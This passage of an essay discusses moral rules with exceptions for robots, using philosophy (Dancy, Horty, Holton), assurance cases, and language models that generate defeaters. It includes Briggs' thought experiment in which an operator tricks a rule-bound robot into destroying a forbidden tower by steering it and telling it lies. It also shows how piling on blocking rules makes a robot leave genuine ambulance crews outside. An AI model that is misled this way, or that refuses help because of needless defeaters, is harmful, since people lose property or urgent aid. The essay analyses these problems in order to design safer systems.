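Some philosophers believe that no list of exceptions to a moral rule could be complete. The best-known argument comes from Jonathan Dancy. Suppose you borrow a book from a friend and then learn that she stole it from the library. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. Dancy holds that in this case it is no reason at all, so the library's claim has nothing to outweigh. In other cases, the same feature might even be a reason for the opposite act. The view that reasons depend on context is called holism, and Dancy uses it to support moral particularism, which denies that moral judgment depends on principles. If context can always change what a feature counts for, no finite principle can capture how it counts.

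John Horty replies that a finite set of defaults can produce just this kind of change. In his notation, the library book needs only two:

b₁: Borrowed ⇒ Return

b₂: Stolen ⇒ Out(b₁)

If the book is stolen, b₂ excludes b₁, and Borrowed is no longer a reason for anything. Priorities can also vary with the circumstances, as they did with the nurse's note and the dispenser's log. So the same fact counts differently in different contexts, even though the defaults never change. Thomason describes Horty's own position as more moderate than Dancy's.

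Horty's reply shows that holism does not by itself rule out principles, as Dancy accepts. But it does not show that any particular set of defaults is complete. A robot without b₂ would return the stolen book to the thief. If b₂ covered stolen books but not borrowed ones, the robot would still return a book that the friend had borrowed from somebody else and promised to bring back. Horty's method lets designers add each exception they discover, including exceptions to priorities. The question of completeness then applies to the rules about which rules count, rather than the rules about what to do.

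The disagreement depends on how many features can matter. If moral verdicts depended on only 20 yes-or-no features, a table with 1,048,576 rows would capture every verdict, however much the features interacted. That table would be a finite principle, though nobody could learn it. Particularists must therefore claim either that the relevant features have no fixed limit or, more weakly, that any adequate principle would be too long to use. Examples like the stolen book make the first claim plausible, since people keep inventing new ones, but no number of examples can prove it.

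Researchers in machine ethics have raised a related objection, that default logic misses the open-ended way people recognize what is relevant. A spy, as a human being, ought to tell the truth, but spies have to lie, so a designer might rank the default about spies higher. That ranking gives the wrong result when the spy's doctor asks about his symptoms, or when his wife asks whether he has picked up their son from school. The designer can make the ranking depend on whether the spy is at work, but the doctor may turn out to be an enemy agent. People seem to notice which part of the context matters without running through everything they know, and nobody has explained how to write that ability down as a set of rules. Default logic leaves out the step of noticing that a case needs a new description, though the objection doesn't show that it gets any of these cases wrong once somebody has described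 them.

Richard Holton makes room for exceptions in a different way. He observes that a simple universal generalization cannot have exceptions, only counterexamples. If all swans are white, a black swan refutes the statement. A defeasible rule is one to which people can make exceptions without rejecting it. In an article from 2002, he proposed that moral arguments contain a premise that he calls "that's it", which means roughly that nothing further is relevant. The argument about the book would then go as follows:

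1. You borrowed the book from your friend.
2. If you borrowed a book from somebody, and that's it, you ought to return it to her.
3. That's it.
4. So you ought to return it to her.

This argument is valid in classical logic, and it remains valid after the robot learns about the theft, which shows instead that the third premise was false. Holton can therefore accept that no moral principle lists all its exceptions and still keep true moral principles and ordinary deduction. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks exceptions make moral principles impossible. It helps the robot less, because the robot has to know when it may assert "that's it". If it does so whenever it knows of no defeater, it is still reasoning by default, but if it waits for proof that no defeater exists, it will never return a book.

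The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggests treating a principle as provisionally universal. Somebody who adopts such a principle knows that unforeseen cases may show it to be wrong, and commits to revising it when one does. A mere generalization needs no such revision, because everybody expects it to have exceptions. Designers who followed this approach would treat each newly discovered defeater as a fault to repair. This is sensible, but a long period without repairs would not show that the rules were complete, because the robot might have been lucky or might have met exceptions that nobody noticed.

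Revising a rule also requires judging what went wrong. Thomason asks how a reasoner who learns defaults from experience can tell evidence against a default from an exception to it, and he is not sure that anyone has a good answer. If the woman's family complains three times that the robot kept a harmful secret, the designers might add three exceptions, or they might conclude that robots for old people should not promise secrecy.

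### One rule about soda cans

Even a complete list of defeaters would not help a robot that failed to work out that one of them was present. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that this can be very hard even when the ethics is trivial. He imagines a robot with a single moral rule, which forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot is in a room with towers of different colors and knows who owns each of them. All of them belong to the operator except the red one. In defeasible deontic logic, its rules could be

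k₁: commanded(a) ⇒_O a

k₂: topplesOthersTower(a) ⇒_O ¬a

k₂ > k₁

When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then steers it to face the tower and tells it to go straight ahead. The robot obeys and drives into the tower. It has detected the tower and has information about who owns it, but it has no rule for inferring that going straight will knock the tower down.

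The designers can add that rule, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighboring tower might fall onto it. If the robot can also throw things, move towers or repaint them, the number of cases grows again. Briggs compares the operator to McCarthy's inventive puzzle-solver, except that the operator has bad intentions.

Even if the designers could write down every rule of this kind, the robot would have too much to infer. With only four movement commands (straight, back, left and right), there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of ten commands. Briggs recalls a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which one robot fails because it is busy deriving irrelevant consequences, and an improved model fails because it is busy listing the consequences to ignore. Philosophers call this the frame problem, the question of how a system can find the consequences that matter without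 first examining all the others.

Identifying every defeater is harder when the robot can also learn from conversation. Briggs's next robot believes whatever people tell it, so the operator says that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is green. A better model trusts its sensors over the operator's word. The operator then claims that the owner has given him the tower, which no sensor can disprove. The designers next build a robot that stops believing anything the operator says once he has given a forbidden order. This stops a liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who mixed up the towers, because the robot won't believe the explanation.

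Briggs concludes that the robot needs to understand what people believe and intend. Before it judges the operator, it should find out whether he knows the rule, realizes that his order will destroy the tower, and still wants it destroyed. It could ask him, but then it has to decide whether to believe his answers. A care robot has the same problem when a caller claims that the woman has agreed to let him hear about her health.

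These robots are thought experiments, and much of their trouble comes from a determined liar and commands in ordinary language. Briggs thinks nothing in principle prevents a solution, though it may be far off. Designers could avoid some of the tricks now by closing the domain. A robot that accepts only commands that name a tower cannot be steered into the red one. A robot that checks a written register of owners can ignore the story about the gift, but it would also refuse an operator who really had been given the tower that morning.

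## Searching for missing defeaters and acting despite doubt

Designers who cannot prove that their list of defeaters is complete can still look for missing ones. Safety engineers have the most developed methods for this. They borrowed the idea of a defeater from Pollock and apply it to assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Regulators often require an assurance case before they approve a safety-critical system.

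### How an assurance case handles doubt

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain the method using the example of an electric light that an electrician has just installed. The top claim is that the light is OK, and the subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A side claim is that nothing else needs to be considered. It plays the same role as "that's it" in Holton's argument about the borrowed book, and it is false if the engineers have overlooked a defeater.

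A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even a vague feeling that something is missing. Suppose the reviewer objects to the side claim because all three parts might work today and fail next week. Somebody then has to investigate, and finds that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. That answers the worry about the bulb, but nobody has checked how long the switch and the wiring will last. The doubt stays open, so the claim that the light is OK counts as unsupported. The engineers should now specify how long the light has to keep working and argue that it will.

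If the engineers refute a doubt, the original claim stands, and they can keep the doubt and their answer on file in case a later reviewer raises it again. If the doubt proves correct, they normally have to change the argument and possibly the system. They can instead accept the doubt as a residual risk if they can explain why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a calculation that treats an accepted doubt as false, just like a refuted one. A system whose assurance case has no open doubts may therefore still have dangers that the engineers knowingly accepted.

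The care robot's program treated any danger it could not prove as absent. An assurance case reverses the burden of proof, because a single uninvestigated doubt leaves a claim unsupported. But until someone raises a doubt, the software treats every step of the argument as sound, so the engineers are also reasoning by default.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists rebutting and undercutting defeaters, as well as undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence. For example, the electrician may have tested the wiring with a broken meter.

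Bloomfield and colleagues considered non-monotonic logic and decided that it serves a different purpose. It is used to draw conclusions while exceptions and contradictions remain, whereas engineers are supposed to fix any flaw they find before they finish the case. A care robot needs both approaches. Its designers can add a missing rule about fraud, but they cannot remove the conflict between keeping the woman's confidence and protecting her grandson, so the robot has to reason with it.

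### Looking for doubts on purpose

In eliminative argumentation, engineers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason why it might be. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein based the method on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that one could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. For example, a light is faulty if its bulb, switch or wiring is faulty, so an engineer who rules out all three has shown that it works. This conclusion depends on having listed every possible fault. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that such methods do not guarantee that engineers will identify every relevant defeater.

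In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) consider an assurance case finished only when the engineers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Engineers therefore need to search thoroughly for doubts, much as they search for hazards in the system. Limiting the standard to credible doubts makes it achievable but leaves room for error, because nobody can judge the credibility of a doubt they haven't thought of.

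One of their suggestions is to have a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. Another is to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. For a claim c and evidence e, they recommend measures such as

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)).

This measure is close to 1 if the evidence strongly favors the claim and close to 0 if it favors neither side. Suppose c is the claim that the care robot's rules about secrets are adequate, and e is that nobody complained for a year. With invented numbers, the chance of no complaints might be 98% if the rules are adequate and 94% if they aren't, because people rarely find out about secrets that the robot wrongly kept. The measure is then 0.04 / 1.92, or about 0.02, so a year without complaints is very weak evidence. If a panel reviewed the conversations and found no problem, the probabilities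 might be 90% and 30%, which gives 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgments to exact figures here, but comparing the two probabilities is useful with either.

When they are unsure whether they have listed every source of doubt, they add an item called "other doubts" to the diagram. This shows readers that the argument has a gap but, like the item "something else" on the robot's list, doesn't show what is missing.

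Assurance 2.0 makes engineers record and answer the doubts they have, but it is less clear whether it makes them find more. Bloomfield and Rushby left the usefulness of countercases to later evaluation, and the 2024 report by Bloomfield and colleagues leaves systematic search for defeaters to a separate document. The project behind *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) held workshops to help identify defeaters, which at least brings in people with different experience.

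### Checklists and records

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched two decades of publications for safety arguments that came with defeaters. They found few, and ended up with six arguments from 10 papers, including some of their own about small drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories:

| Category | Example for a drone |
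|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery has never had a fault, so it must be healthy. |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected. |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests did not include turbulence. |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the radio. |
| Structure | A short circuit damages the only transmitter. |
| Adversaries | Somebody jams the radio on purpose. |
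| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector. |

A checklist like this could have helped the care robot's designers. Under "adversaries", they might have asked who would benefit from the robot's silence and thought of a swindler. The last category is less helpful because it includes "unknown unknowns", and a reminder that these exist does not help anyone find one. Gohar and colleagues also warn that following a fixed list may make people less creative. The taxonomy organizes the search, but they left tests with users to future work, and nobody has shown that engineers who use it find more defeaters.

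Many of the same researchers then studied how to record defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. The resulting form, published in June 2026, records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it occurs, and how to deal with it.

One sample card concerns a drone that flies out of its operator's sight and combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. In glare or partial cloud, the sensors disagree and the drone alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The safety argument depended on the sensors compensating for each other's errors, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, should help with glare but does nothing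 about clouds. A reviewer can easily spot this gap because the card puts the cause and the remedy on the same page.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on the drone and on a molecular program, in which DNA molecules carry out a computation. They have not yet tested the cards with other users, so the cards too have only been shown to organize information. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company documents many harmless doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

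### Language models as defeater finders

Language models can suggest doubts quickly, and there is some evidence that they find real ones. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), models generated 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The cases' developers confirmed that 25% of the suggestions, or about 43, were reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

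The developers had already written these arguments, so 43 valid doubts is a useful result. The other 128 or so suggestions took time to read and reject, though Viger and colleagues report few serious fabrications among them. The 25% is the share of suggestions that were good. It does not show what share of the existing defeaters the models found, or whether engineers would have found fewer in the same time. The test dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

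Even the hit rate depends on who judges the suggestions. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compared two safety experts' ratings of how well the same suggestions described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest value was for the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters, on which the experts agreed in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as chance would predict.

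Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating instead. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, but it had learned from suggestions on which the two experts agreed, which are presumably the easier ones. The program rates whether a suggestion is specific and relevant, not whether the danger is real, so a clearly written false alarm could score well.

They also report Graydon's (2025) warning that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. Many so-called defeaters, such as a badly calibrated battery monitor, are failures of the system rather than flaws in the reasoning, so engineers need to study the system, in this case the battery, to find them.

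### What numbers can add

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the argument that an advanced AI model is unable to give attackers significant help with cyberattacks. They calculated how confidence in the parts of the argument affects confidence in the whole. If doubt is 1 minus confidence, a cautious rule is to add up the doubts. With seven parts and 99.3% confidence in each, the total doubt is

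7 × 0.7% = 4.9%,

which leaves about 95% confidence in the conclusion. The fragment they studied had just seven parts, and a full safety case has many more. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about future events. They note that independent arguments for the same claim might ease the problem.

Barrett and colleagues had language models imitate a panel of experts to estimate the individual probabilities. Other people can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over asking a few engineers, but models with similar training may share blind spots. Barrett and colleagues also suggest prioritizing defeaters by how likely each is to prove correct, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. To find defeaters, they recommend assigning outside reviewers to look for flaws. These proposals help developers decide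 where to spend their time, but Barrett and colleagues did not measure whether developers who follow them find more defeaters.

Statistics can also put a limit on how common unlisted defeaters are, without anyone having to describe them. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a panel reviews 300 independent cases from the care robot's work and finds no defeater that is missing from the rules. Let p be the chance that a case contains one. The chance of 300 clean cases in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 1%, this would be

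0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

This result would be surprising if p were 1% or more, so the designers can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. In general, n clean cases give an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n.

That limit still allows a rate just under 1%, which would mean a new defeater about every ten days if the robot hears ten confidences a day. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the panel would have to review about 300,000 cases without finding a new defeater.

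The designers must also count every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if its testers ignore earlier failures. If p stays at 1% and the designers restart the count whenever the panel finds a new defeater, they will still get 300 clean cases in a row after about 1,940 cases on average. The panel also has to recognize defeaters. If it misses half of them, the limit rises from 1% to 2%. If it has no way of learning that the man online is a swindler, it will count his case as clean.

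Good-Turing estimation, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is useful when the panel has found some new defeaters. Suppose it reviews 1,000 cases, each with at most one defeater, and six kinds of defeater turn up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next case contains a kind nobody has seen is

6 / 1,000 = 0.6%.

We can see why by removing each case from the sample in turn and checking whether its defeater appears in any of the other 999. For exactly six cases it doesn't, so six in 1,000 would have had a defeater we hadn't seen. If no kind of defeater appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but the list could still be incomplete.

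Both methods assume that future cases resemble the sample. If the panel reviewed robots in retirement homes and the company then sells them to families with teenagers, the old figures no longer apply. Three hundred conversations with the same woman are not 300 independent cases either. An adversary causes the most trouble, because he picks the case himself. A swindler who discovers that the robot reacts to the word "money" will ask for gift cards instead, however rare such requests were in the sample.

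### Acting while a doubt remains

Even after this search, the robot will meet cases that its designers did not foresee. They can prepare for these by having it monitor the assumptions behind its rules. The rule about secrets might assume, for example, that keeping one does the woman no serious harm, so the designers could have the robot check whether she still pays her bills. If she misses an electricity payment, the robot has a reason to reconsider its silence, even though it has no rule about fraud. Monitoring can reveal an unlisted defeater by its effects. But the designers have to choose in advance what to monitor, and if the woman pays the swindler out of her savings, checking her bills won't reveal the harm until the savings run out.

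The robot could also ask a person. Asking the daughter whether to tell her the secret would give most of it away, but the robot can talk to the woman or, if the woman has agreed, to an adviser like the one who corrects GRACE. Or it could delay, perhaps by suggesting that the woman wait a week before sending more money, since an honest man would probably still be there.

If none of this settles the matter, the robot needs a fallback, an action that is acceptable under most of the defeaters that might be present. Suppose the robot cannot tell whether the man is honest, or whether the daughter herself is after her mother's money:

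| Action | The man is honest | The man is a swindler | The daughter wants the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| say nothing | good | very bad | acceptable |
| tell the daughter | breaks a confidence | good | very bad |
| warn the woman and offer to call her bank with her | slightly insulting | may stop the payments | acceptable |

Warning the woman may not be the best action in any column, but it is never very bad. It also keeps her secret and leaves the decision to her. The drone's designers planned a similar fallback. If the drone may have missed another aircraft, it can descend quickly and land where it is. Even that is not always safe, since it may be above a highway.

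Doing nothing often looks like the natural fallback, but it can be the worse mistake. Suppose the woman collapses at night, the robot calls an ambulance, and people in uniform arrive at the locked front door. The robot has the rule

emergency, crew ⇒ unlock.

Its designers worry about burglars in disguise, so they add a defeater rule that blocks the unlocking if the camera cannot read a badge. Later they add others, for a missing vehicle, an unfamiliar uniform and so on. Suppose that in 1,000 such emergencies, 998 of the crews are real and two are burglars, and that each defeater rule wrongly blocks 5% of the real crews, independently of the others. With k rules, the share of real crews left outside is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

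| Defeater rules | Real crews left outside |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 998 |
| 1 | about 50 |
| 3 | about 142 |
| 10 | about 400 |

Each rule looks sensible and blocks only one crew in 20, but together the ten block two in five. At best they stop two burglars. Ten rules would be worthwhile only if letting in a burglar were about 200 times as bad as leaving a crew outside while the woman may be dying. The numbers are invented, but every added defeater can block an act that should go ahead, and people who add defeaters after an incident tend to think of the act they want to prevent.

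The designers can have the robot take doubts into account without keeping the door locked for every one. If the camera cannot read a badge, the robot could turn on all the lights and call the ambulance service, then unlock the door as soon as the service confirms the crew, or after 30 seconds if nobody answers. If the crew is real, this delays them by at most half a minute. A burglar who waits might still get in, so the designers may want the robot to refuse entry outright when it has strong evidence, such as the ambulance service replying that its crew is still ten minutes away.
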